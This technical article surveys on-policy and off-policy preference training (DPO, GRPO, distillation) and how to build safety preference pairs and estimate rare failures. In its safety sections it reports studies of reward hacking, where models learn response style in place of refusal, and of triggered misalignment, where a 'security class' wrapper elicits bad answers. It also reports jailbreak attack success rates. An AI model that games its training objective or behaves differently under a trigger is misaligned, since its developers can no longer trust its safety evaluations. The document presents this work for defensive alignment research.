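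Reusing samples did less harm than expected. PPO could take eight gradient steps on each batch without losing performance. A method that imitates the best of several samples improved with two steps per batch but got worse with many more, probably because it has no way to discard stale responses.

Before training, a developer can check the main condition, how often the reference model gives good responses, by drawing a few dozen responses per prompt and scoring them. If good responses are common, one batch may be enough. If they make up a few percent, repeated sampling should help. If there are none, the judge can only rank bad responses, and better ones have to come from another source. Good responses are common in a model that already refuses nearly every dangerous request, so one batch would seem enough by this check even if a rare failure remains.

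### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, give a mathematical account based on coverage. They describe each response by a list of numerical features $\phi$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of these features under policy $\pi$, which records how much they vary between its responses to a prompt. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by a sampling policy $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

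$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi)$$

This means no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target as under the sampling policy. A lower $C$ is better. Suppose the only feature is whether a response cites a source. If half of the target's responses do, the feature's variance under the target is 0.25. If 1% of the starting policy's responses do, its variance under that policy is 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25.

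Variance matters because DPO learns from differences within pairs. If both responses cite a source, or neither does, the pair provides no information about citations. When the policy cites sources 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs contain one response with a citation and one without. Once it cites sources 10% of the time, 18% of pairs do, and $C$ falls to 2.8.

In each on-policy round, DPO fits a new policy to that round's $n$ pairs alone. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues prove that

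$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A smaller distance improves the coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance again. To see how quickly this can work, take their general upper bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and 400 pairs per round, and set all the constants to 1:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.00 |
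| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

If all 1,600 pairs had come from the starting policy, coverage would have stayed at 403 and the distance would have been 0.50. Reaching 0.053 with pairs from that policy alone would take about 144,000 of them. By the fourth round, coverage is almost as good as it can be, and only a larger batch would reduce the error much further.

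The first batch also has to be large enough to start the cycle. With 40 pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first round, which is no better than 3. On-policy sampling does not remove this minimum, because the first batch always comes from the starting policy.

To reach a final error of $\varepsilon$, any learner that uses only pairs sampled from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 10,000 and about 4.6.

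However, the on-policy total must also be at least about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is a limit on the starting distance. If $C = 1{,}000$ and $R^2 = 12$, this minimum is 120,000 samples, compared with 10 million for the restricted learner. The reduction is 83-fold, far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction calculated from the factors alone. The full advantage appears only when the starting coverage is much worse.

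If the pairs in a fixed dataset come from another model, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's. An outside dataset that covers the target well can therefore be a better first batch than the starting policy's own samples.

The proof also suggests how to divide a sampling budget. The number of pairs needed to reduce the error by a given proportion grows with $C(r)/r^2$. In the example, this quantity is 45 at a distance of 3, 7.4 at 1, and 122 at 0.1. Large batches are therefore most useful at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining error is small.

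These results assume a linear softmax policy, in which a response's log-probability differs from the starting policy's by a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from normalization. They also assume that the target has this form, that its responses vary in every feature, and that the labeller exactly follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true reward. A biased labeller would lead the policy to a different target, and faster convergence would not correct this.

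In practice, the gains from drawing new samples are more modest. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of off-policy DPO. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, at 57.2 against 55.5.

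### Samplers that look for informative pairs

Sampling from the current policy may not be the most efficient way to improve it. Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid sampler that draws half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed distribution calculated before training. They calculate the fixed distribution using G-optimal design, an experiment-planning method that minimizes the largest prediction error. With $d$ features, two rounds of roughly $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs are then enough, however poor the starting coverage. But the calculation optimizes over every possible response to each prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text, and they did not test the sampler in their language-model experiments.

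*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) compares how quickly gradient descent converges with different samplers. The analysis assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every response and rewards between 0 and 1. If the sampler picks responses uniformly, the error in the reward difference between any two responses is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. With the paper's mixed sampler, it is at most $0.611^{2^T - 1}$. After five updates, these bounds are 0.07 and about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

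The mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly. For the rest, it tends to pair a response that training has made more probable, relative to the reference model, with one that training has made less probable. DPO learns more slowly from these pairs because the sigmoid is flatter when the reward gap is large, and extra samples compensate.

For language models, Shi and colleagues replace uniform sampling with samples from the current policy and approximate the rest by combining the logits of the policy and the reference model. After three rounds on the safety dataset Safe-RLHF, the win rate against the reference model was 73.3% for vanilla DPO, 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 80.7% for their mixed sampler. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors.

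### What the guarantees protect

A small error in these theorems can coexist with a large error on a rare, dangerous response. For the hybrid sampler, Kim and colleagues weight each error by how much the corresponding feature varies under the target policy. Suppose the target shows a dangerous behaviour once in a million responses, and the trained policy shows it a thousand times as often. If the behaviour is a feature of its own, the error in its parameter is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, but the weighted error is only

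$$\sqrt{10^{-6}} \times 6.9 \approx 0.007$$

This is within a tolerance of 0.01, so the guarantee would hold for a policy that misbehaves once in a thousand responses.

The guarantee for plain on-policy DPO is stronger because it limits the unweighted distance between parameters. At a distance of 0.01, no response's probability is wrong by more than about 2%. But the required batch size is proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of any combination of features under the target. If a dangerous behaviour is a feature and the target produces it once in a million responses, $1/\lambda$ is at least about a million, so protecting against that behaviour is possible in theory but requires an enormous sample.

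Good coverage also does not guarantee that the data contain the failures. If the starting policy shows the behaviour once in 10,000 responses and the target once in a million, the behaviour is a hundred times as common under the starting policy. It is therefore very well covered by this definition, even though a batch of 400 pairs would probably contain no example. Checking coverage this way reveals good responses that the sampler misses, but not bad ones.

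The analysis by Shi and colleagues has a similar limit. Their convergence theorem covers every pair of responses because the uniform part of the sampling is equally likely to draw any of them. The practical version samples from the policy instead, so it loses this coverage. They also bound the loss in overall performance by an average over pairs, with one response from the target and one from the current policy. A failure with probability one in a million under both adds only about two millionths of its reward error to this average. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a catastrophic answer cannot count for much more than an ordinary bad one.

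### Starting with outside data

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better depends on the model and its previous training. They took prompts and off-policy responses from UltraFeedback and labelled all the pairs with the same preference model, PairRM. They then trained three models for two rounds, using on-policy or off-policy pairs in each round. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate from each starting point, in percentage points. The last column gives the result of a test for choosing between the two sources.

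| Starting point | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| – after an off-policy round | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| – after an on-policy round | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| – after an off-policy round | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| – after an on-policy round | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
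| – after an off-policy round | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| – after an on-policy round | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |

Zephyr's win rate reached 33.3% with an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has not yet learned what good responses look like and benefits most from varied examples. In the preference fine-tuning stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs. To separate these properties from the source of the data, they trained Zephyr on off-policy pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama pairs added only 5.4 points to the SFT model, about as much as Zephyr's own samples. When Zephyr had already been through a round of off-policy training, the Llama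 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples. Quality therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the on-policy advantage in the later stage.

Their boundary test decides which stage a model is in:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current policy and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each on-policy response with each off-policy one, which gives four comparisons.
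3. Add up the wins for each source over all the prompts.
4. Train on off-policy pairs if the off-policy responses win more often, and on on-policy pairs otherwise.

The boundary score is the on-policy responses' share of wins. The paper's printed formula uses the off-policy share, which contradicts its own rule. The test picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points above and for all six in a further check on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although some of the differences were well under a point. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. PairRM ranked its responses higher 58% of the time, but they won only 46% of comparisons after correction for length, so a bias toward longer answers may have caused the error.

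It also failed once when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another preference-training method. Llama-3 had a score of 0.66 after an off-policy round, but training it on its own samples cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

The test only establishes which source the preference model ranks higher. Because it doesn't measure variety, it supports the simpler rule of using whichever source has better responses at least as well as it supports the two-stage account. It also doesn't measure whether either source contains a particular failure.

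Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments compared newer with older samples from the model being trained, while Sun and colleagues compared the model's samples with those of other, often stronger models. This difference may explain why the results for the weaker models seem to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' claim that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare. Repeated sampling can build on good responses if the first batch contains a few. If it contains hardly any, outside data can supply them, and later rounds can use the model's own samples.

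### How stale the samples can be

A developer who uses on-policy data must also decide how often to update the copy of the model that generates it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with semi-online DPO, which copies the trained weights to the generator every $s$ steps. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems and ordinary chat prompts. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average.

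| Training | Steps between updates | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Updating every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating at every step, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffled data did no harm. It is also more efficient, because the generator can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same approach to design proteins, and samples at a higher temperature in training than in evaluation to get more varied candidates.

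An interval of 100 steps between updates worked for mathematics but not for chat. The model got through the chat experiment's 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, so it would have seen each one about three times before an update. The mathematics dataset had over 200,000 problems. The two tasks also used different training settings, so the age of the samples may not have been the only cause of the instability.

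Samples became less varied even with frequent updates. In the mathematics runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are, fell sharply with both online and semi-online training. As entropy falls, later batches contain fewer unusual responses, including unusual failures.

Developers also have to decide whether to update the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that keeping it fixed during mathematics training made responses more likely to become very short and less accurate. Kim and colleagues, however, recommend keeping it fixed, because the effect of the reward otherwise accumulates. If one full round makes a response ten times as probable relative to another, five rounds with a moving reference make it $10^5$ times as probable. In their experiments, REBEL, a related method with a moving reference, reached a win rate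 of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. If the reference moves, a small KL divergence in each round does not keep the policy close to the original SFT model, so safety checks on that model become less informative about the policy.

Later work on staleness mostly concerns reinforcement learning, where the generator often runs alongside training to save time. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models with GRPO in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* and found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps between generator updates. If a learning rate is barely stable with updates every 4 steps, updating every 16 steps would call for about a quarter of that rate.

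In unstable runs, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before collapse. Rewards could rise for a long time before then, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe. Song and colleagues recommend testing the chosen settings for the full length of the real run.

Corrections to the training method can extend the limit on sample age. *GAC* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on reasoning benchmarks with samples 16 steps old, compared with 53.8% for fully synchronized GRPO. Uncorrected GRPO collapsed when the samples were 32 steps old. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to importance weights, which compare a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. If one response out of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is equivalent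 to only about four equally weighted samples. Their method lowers the learning rate when this effective sample size falls, and training remained stable with samples up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and programming while using fewer samples.

DPO does not use importance weights, so these limits do not apply to it directly. Based on the semi-online results, an interval of 5 to 10 steps is a reasonable starting point for DPO, with a lower learning rate if the interval has to be longer.

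## Building preference pairs for safety training

Most comparisons of response sources measure average helpfulness or mathematical skill, where on-policy pairs often have only a modest advantage. The source can matter much more when the pairs are about harm. Training with on-policy rejected responses can even make a model less safe if the chosen responses come from a different source.

### Attack success by source of the pair

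*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. The researchers then built preference pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and ran DPO for three epochs.

To test the models, they used 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5. These are the averages and ranges over the six models:

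| Chosen | Rejected | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |
| Response from a larger open model | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's preferred response | Dataset's rejected response | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
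| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |

Preference pairs with chosen responses from GPT-4o and rejected responses from the model being trained led to nearly four times as many successful attacks as pairs with both responses from that model, even though GPT-4o rarely helps with plainly harmful requests. Using only the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, benchmark scores hardly differed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the safety problem.

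Two rows of the table use the dataset's preferred responses as chosen and differ only in their rejected responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with on-policy ones raised the average attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%, and the rate rose for every model. Making the rejected responses on-policy is therefore not enough to improve safety.

Labelling explains some of this. In the three worst kinds of pairs, the chosen response was picked by source alone, and nobody checked that the model's own response was worse. If the model had refused and the dataset's preferred response had complied, DPO trained the model against refusing. If both had refused, the pair resembled the refusal pairs that lowered refusal rates in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. In the other four kinds, a person or a reward model compared the two responses. The full results do not include GPT-4o pairs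 labelled by a reward model, which would have separated the effect of the source from that of the labels. They also omit the SFT models before DPO, so they do not show whether the mixed pairs damaged safety or only failed to improve it.

The evidence is also limited because the models are small and 100 prompts are too few to reliably detect rare harm. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern after training on prompts from a second safety dataset, HH-RLHF. But they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

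The ranking also depends on the judge. A simpler measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. By that measure, the pool of 11 models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36.3%, compared with 54.2% for the model's own pairs. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained on its own pairs, the rate was 68% by the phrase list and 3% by GPT-4o's judgments. The model may have declined in unusual words or given useless answers, which the phrase list would count as successes. The three mixed kinds of pairs had the highest average attack success rates by both measures.

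### How style can replace safety

The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were used as chosen, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high with the model's own pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, in which a model meets its training objective without learning what the developer intended. The model can distinguish chosen from rejected responses by style alone, as may have happened with the mixed mathematics pairs.

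Suppose that GPT-4o writes the chosen responses and refuses 95% of the harmful prompts, while the model writes the rejected ones and refuses 60%, independently of GPT-4o. Only the chosen response refuses in $0.95 \times 0.40 = 38\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected one refuses in $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$. In the remaining 59%, both refuse or both comply. Refusal is therefore favored in a net 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o's style is favored in all of them. If the two features are equally easy to learn, the first update pushes the model nearly three times as hard towards the style as towards refusal.

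Learning the difference in style between the chosen and rejected responses can shrink a pair's weight in the gradient to almost nothing. Style affects every token, so small changes in each token's probability add up. After that, the pair hardly changes the model, even if the model has not learned to refuse.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs that combined the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they removed formatting debris and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so none of these changes had a clear effect. The model may have used another cue or a combination of cues, or the labels may have been the main problem.

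DPO can fail to make a model safer even with on-policy pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO, including one with on-policy pairs. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the reward margin reached 1.0 in training, but the model's generated answers did not change. The developers eventually made the model safer with SFT on safe responses.

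Shortcuts can also come from the prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful prompts with a benign one that kept the sensitive words, such as a question about defending against an attack. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on its own samples with GRPO refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the benign ones, so it had mostly learned to react to the sensitive words. The paper's own method kept refusals of harmful prompts at 98.00% and cut refusals of benign ones to 32.67%.

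### Checking pairs with a linear classifier

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to output 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones, to measure how easily the two could be told apart. The scores clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap on the GPT-4o pairs, but overlapped much more on the model's own pairs. Across all the models and kinds of pairs, attack success was lowest when the classifier separated the responses moderately well. The researchers suggest that pairs which are very hard to separate differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

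A developer can run such a test in a few minutes before training:

1. Turn each response into a list of numbers, for example by counting its words or averaging the model's hidden embeddings over its tokens.
2. Set aside a fifth of the prompts, with both of their responses, for testing.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the rest and measure its loss on the test set. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and perfect separation gives a loss near 0.
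4. Compare the scores of refusals from each source, and then the scores of compliant answers from each source.

The last step, an addition to the published test, matters because good safety pairs can also be easy to separate. If every chosen response refuses and every rejected one complies, a classifier can separate them by detecting refusals. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with this contrast raised refusal rates. But if the classifier scores GPT-4o's refusals near 1 and the model's own refusals near 0, it has learned to recognize which model wrote the response. This comparison needs refusals from both models, which the developer may have to generate separately. Wang and colleagues give no threshold for the loss, so the loss is more useful for comparing candidate datasets than for approving one.

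Matching style within the pairs does not cover every style a user might use. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on data in a particular style makes it more vulnerable to jailbreaks in that style. The paper proposes adding a small amount of safety data with the same mix of styles as the rest of the training set.

### Imitating bad responses

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, compared on-policy and off-policy data using SFT rather than preference optimization, so their models learned to imitate bad responses instead of avoiding them. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training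 data.

In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on about 5,000 examples of bad security advice. The advice came from GPT-4.1 itself (on-policy) or from Qwen3-32B (off-policy). In half of the datasets, the user asked for bad advice for a stated educational purpose, and in the other half the user asked an ordinary security question. They then asked the models unrelated questions, with and without a trigger, a wrapper that presented the question as material for a security class:

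| Request in training | Source of the advice | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational | Off-policy | 0% | 11.6% |
| Educational | On-policy | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Off-policy | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary | On-policy | 76.8% | 65.9% |

With the educational request, the off-policy model looked perfectly safe in the ordinary test, but when the trigger was present, it gave misaligned answers in up to 29.8% of attempts at a single question. The on-policy model gave none. Without the educational request, the on-policy model did worse than the off-policy model in the ordinary test.

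On-policy data may help under the educational request because training a model on its own unfiltered answers to the same prompt barely changes it, since the gradients cancel on average. Filtering the answers leaves some net gradient, but probably less than another model's text would produce. The same reasoning may explain why the benefit disappears with ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 seldom gives bad security advice to someone who asks for good advice, so such a response is far from its usual behaviour even if GPT-4.1 wrote it.

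The results also vary between tasks and models. When GPT-4.1 learned from insecure code without an educational request, on-policy data produced 28.7% misalignment, compared with 57.7% for off-policy data. In another experiment, models learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When the test included that prompt, on-policy training reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 16.1% to 15.1% for Qwen3-32B.

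For preference pairs, these experiments are most relevant to Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, which first trains the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses. If the rejected responses are harmful, sampling them from the model itself does not make that training stage safe.

### On-policy distillation for safety

On-policy distillation trains on the model's own failures without needing a rejected response. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. At every token, a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher can correct it from that point.

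Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gave only the teacher an instruction to behave safely. They compared this method with SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's responses and SFT on the student's own responses, using prompts from the same dataset. These are averages over five reasoning models:

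| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of benign prompts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SFT on another model's responses | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| SFT on the model's own responses | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

The two SFT rows use the same loss, so they give the better comparison of data sources. But the student wrote its safe responses under an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier filtered them, so some of the improvement is a general increase in refusals, including of benign prompts. Moving from SFT to distillation changes the loss as well as the freshness of the data. SFT on the model's own responses did better than distillation for three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers.

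Fu and colleagues also found that the teacher and the untrained student disagreed most in the first 10 tokens of a response, where a model starts to comply or refuse. In a follow-up method, *EOPSA* (2026), about 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the training signal. DPO, by contrast, sums the log-ratios of all tokens, so a difference in style throughout a response can outweigh the few words that make it safe or unsafe.

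Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, kept the teacher and student the same and varied the source of the training text. The teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on safety-focused data throughout pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. The average attack success rate was 0.16% with on-policy distillation and 0.31% with off-policy distillation, a difference too small to matter. After both students were fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, the rate rose to 5.16% for the on-policy student and 15.47% for the off-policy student, a gap that a test straight after safety training would have missed.

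The experiment used a single teacher, and the two methods minimized the KL divergence in opposite directions, which may account for some of the gap. The teacher also mattered, since on-policy distillation ended at 15.82% after the same fine-tuning when an ordinary model with later safety training replaced the original.

### A procedure for building a safety pair

1. Collect harmful prompts, and write a benign prompt with the same sensitive words for each. If the trained model later refuses both, it has learned the words.
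2. Sample at least eight responses to each harmful prompt from the model about to be trained. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) uses eight and drops prompts whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. If few prompts survive, the pairs cover only failures that are already common.
3. Label safety separately from quality, and read a sample of the labels. The number of scores should match the number of responses. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge model always refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, which silently removed them from the results.
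4. Pair a safe response with an unsafe one of similar length and quality. The eight-sample recipe takes the safe response with the highest reward and the unsafe one with the lowest. If the reward mainly reflects quality, the rejected responses will be clumsy, and the fluent, detailed answers that could do most harm will rarely be among them.
5. If no response is safe, use a system prompt to make the same model write a refusal, then leave that prompt out of the training example. The developers of the *Index SLM Technical Report* preferred this to human-written refusals, although they published no figures for the comparison. A much lower average token probability for the chosen responses than for the rejected ones is a warning that the refusals are still foreign to the model.
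6. Run the linear classifier. If it can tell who wrote a refusal, replace the outside responses or mix both sources on both sides, with labels based on safety.
7. During DPO, generate answers to held-out harmful and benign prompts at regular intervals. Stop if the loss nears zero in the first few steps while the answers stay the same, or if refusals of benign prompts climb.
8. Test the finished model on several kinds of attack and on prompts that imitate the format of the training data. Repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, even if that data is harmless.

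## Working out which failures ordinary sampling will miss

On-policy rejected responses directly cover only failures that the model already produces on the developer's prompts often enough to turn up in the samples. Training may also make other failures rarer or more common, depending on how the model generalizes. A developer can estimate which failures a planned batch is likely to contain.

### How many failures a batch contains

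Suppose a developer samples 8 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 480,000 in total. If each response shows a dangerous behaviour with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of examples among $n$ responses is $np$. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$.

| Rate of the behaviour | Expected in 480,000 samples | Chance of no example | Expected in 100 million deployed responses |
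|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | Almost 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 62% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.048 | 95% | 10 |

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10 million responses would probably never appear in the training data, but users would still see it about 10 times in 100 million responses. That may be less than a day's use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed models process billions of queries daily.

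A sampled failure also has to become a rejected response. Suppose the developer pairs the best of the eight responses with the worst. If the reward model always ranks the dangerous response last, all 4.8 expected examples of a 1-in-100,000 behaviour enter the rejected set. If it ranks dangerous responses no differently from the rest, about 0.6 become rejected responses, about 0.6 become chosen responses, and the developer discards the others.

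### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

The table treats every prompt as equally risky, but a few prompts may account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They find that many prompts, including jailbreaks that seem to fail, have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

Two models can have the same average failure rate of 1 in a million but need different sampling plans. In the first, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million. In the second, one prompt in 500,000 elicits the failure half the time and the others never do. A developer who samples 8 responses to each of 60,000 prompts has a 62% chance of missing the first model's failure and an 89% chance of missing the second's, because the set probably contains no risky prompt for the second model. Sampling 80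 responses per prompt would cut the chance of missing the first model's failure to 0.8% but leave the chance for the second at 89%. Spreading the original 480,000 samples over 240,000 prompts, with two responses each, would lower the chance for the second to 70%.

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They find that, for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ is approximately a power law in $n$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by roughly the same factor.

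For example, suppose the threshold is 1 in a million for the riskiest 1% of prompts and about 1 in 32,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. In base 10, $-\log Q$ falls from 6 to 4.5, which is a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for two more tenfold steps gives about 2.5, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 340 attempts. To measure such small probabilities, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

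When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method assumes test prompts come from the same distribution as deployed ones, so it can't predict a failure that depends on a kind of prompt the test leaves out.

### Why the correction weakens as it works

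On-policy training against a failure also makes that failure harder to sample. A simple calculation shows how this limits the correction. It treats the behaviour as a single option and ignores generalization from any other training example. Suppose the developer draws $N$ new samples per round, always from the current policy, and each example of the failure lowers its log-probability by $c$. A round then lowers the log-probability by about $cNp$, which shrinks along with $p$. Over $k$ rounds, this gives

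$$\frac{1}{p_k} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + cNk$$

With 480,000 samples per round and $c = 1$, a failure that starts at 1 in 1,000 falls to about 1 in 481,000 during the first round. The second round only halves that rate, and reaching 1 in 10 million takes about 21 rounds. Direct pressure therefore weakens once the rate is near one over the number of samples, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many samples in total.

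Other training can then undo some of the progress. If it raises the failure's probability by about 10% per round, the two effects balance at roughly 1 in 4.8 million. At that probability, sampling produces an example about once every ten rounds.

Slightly stale data help here because a batch sampled at the start of a round keeps its examples of the failure even as the policy stops producing them. DPO can then push the failure rate well below 1 in 480,000, because with $\beta = 0.1$ a pair's weight shrinks slowly. But this works only for failures that were in the batch.

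Repeated rounds reveal some failures that the first round missed. Five rounds produce 2.4 million samples, which reduces the chance of missing a 1-in-a-million behaviour from 62% to 9%, if its rate stays the same. For a 1-in-10-million behaviour, the chance is still 79%. Training can also make a hidden failure more common. If its rate rose to 1 in 100,000, the next round would contain about five examples, giving the developer a chance to correct it, provided the prompts still draw it out and the samples have not become too uniform.

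### Responses outside the training data

The calculation doesn't show whether a failure's probability changes while the failure is missing from the data. Pan and colleagues' theorem about responses outside the data implies that it would stay the same. They state the theorem for good responses, but the proof doesn't depend on a response's quality, so it would apply equally to a dangerous one.

The proof treats each response's log-ratio as an independent parameter. The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratios of responses in the preference pairs, so a gradient step does not change any other log-ratio.

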